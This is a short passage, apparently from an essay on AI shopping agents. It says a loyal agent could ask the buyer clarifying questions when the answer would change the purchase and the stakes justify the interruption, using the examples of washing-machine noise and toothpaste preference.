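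A loyal agent would still have to deal with vague requests. Like a good human buyer, it could ask questions whenever the answer is likely to change what it buys and the purchase matters enough to justify the interruption. Asking the woman how much noise she can stand from a washing machine is probably worth a minute of her time, because she will keep the machine for ten years. The agent would have to ask her once whether she cares about toothpaste, and if she doesn't, it could choose between two mint ones without consulting her.
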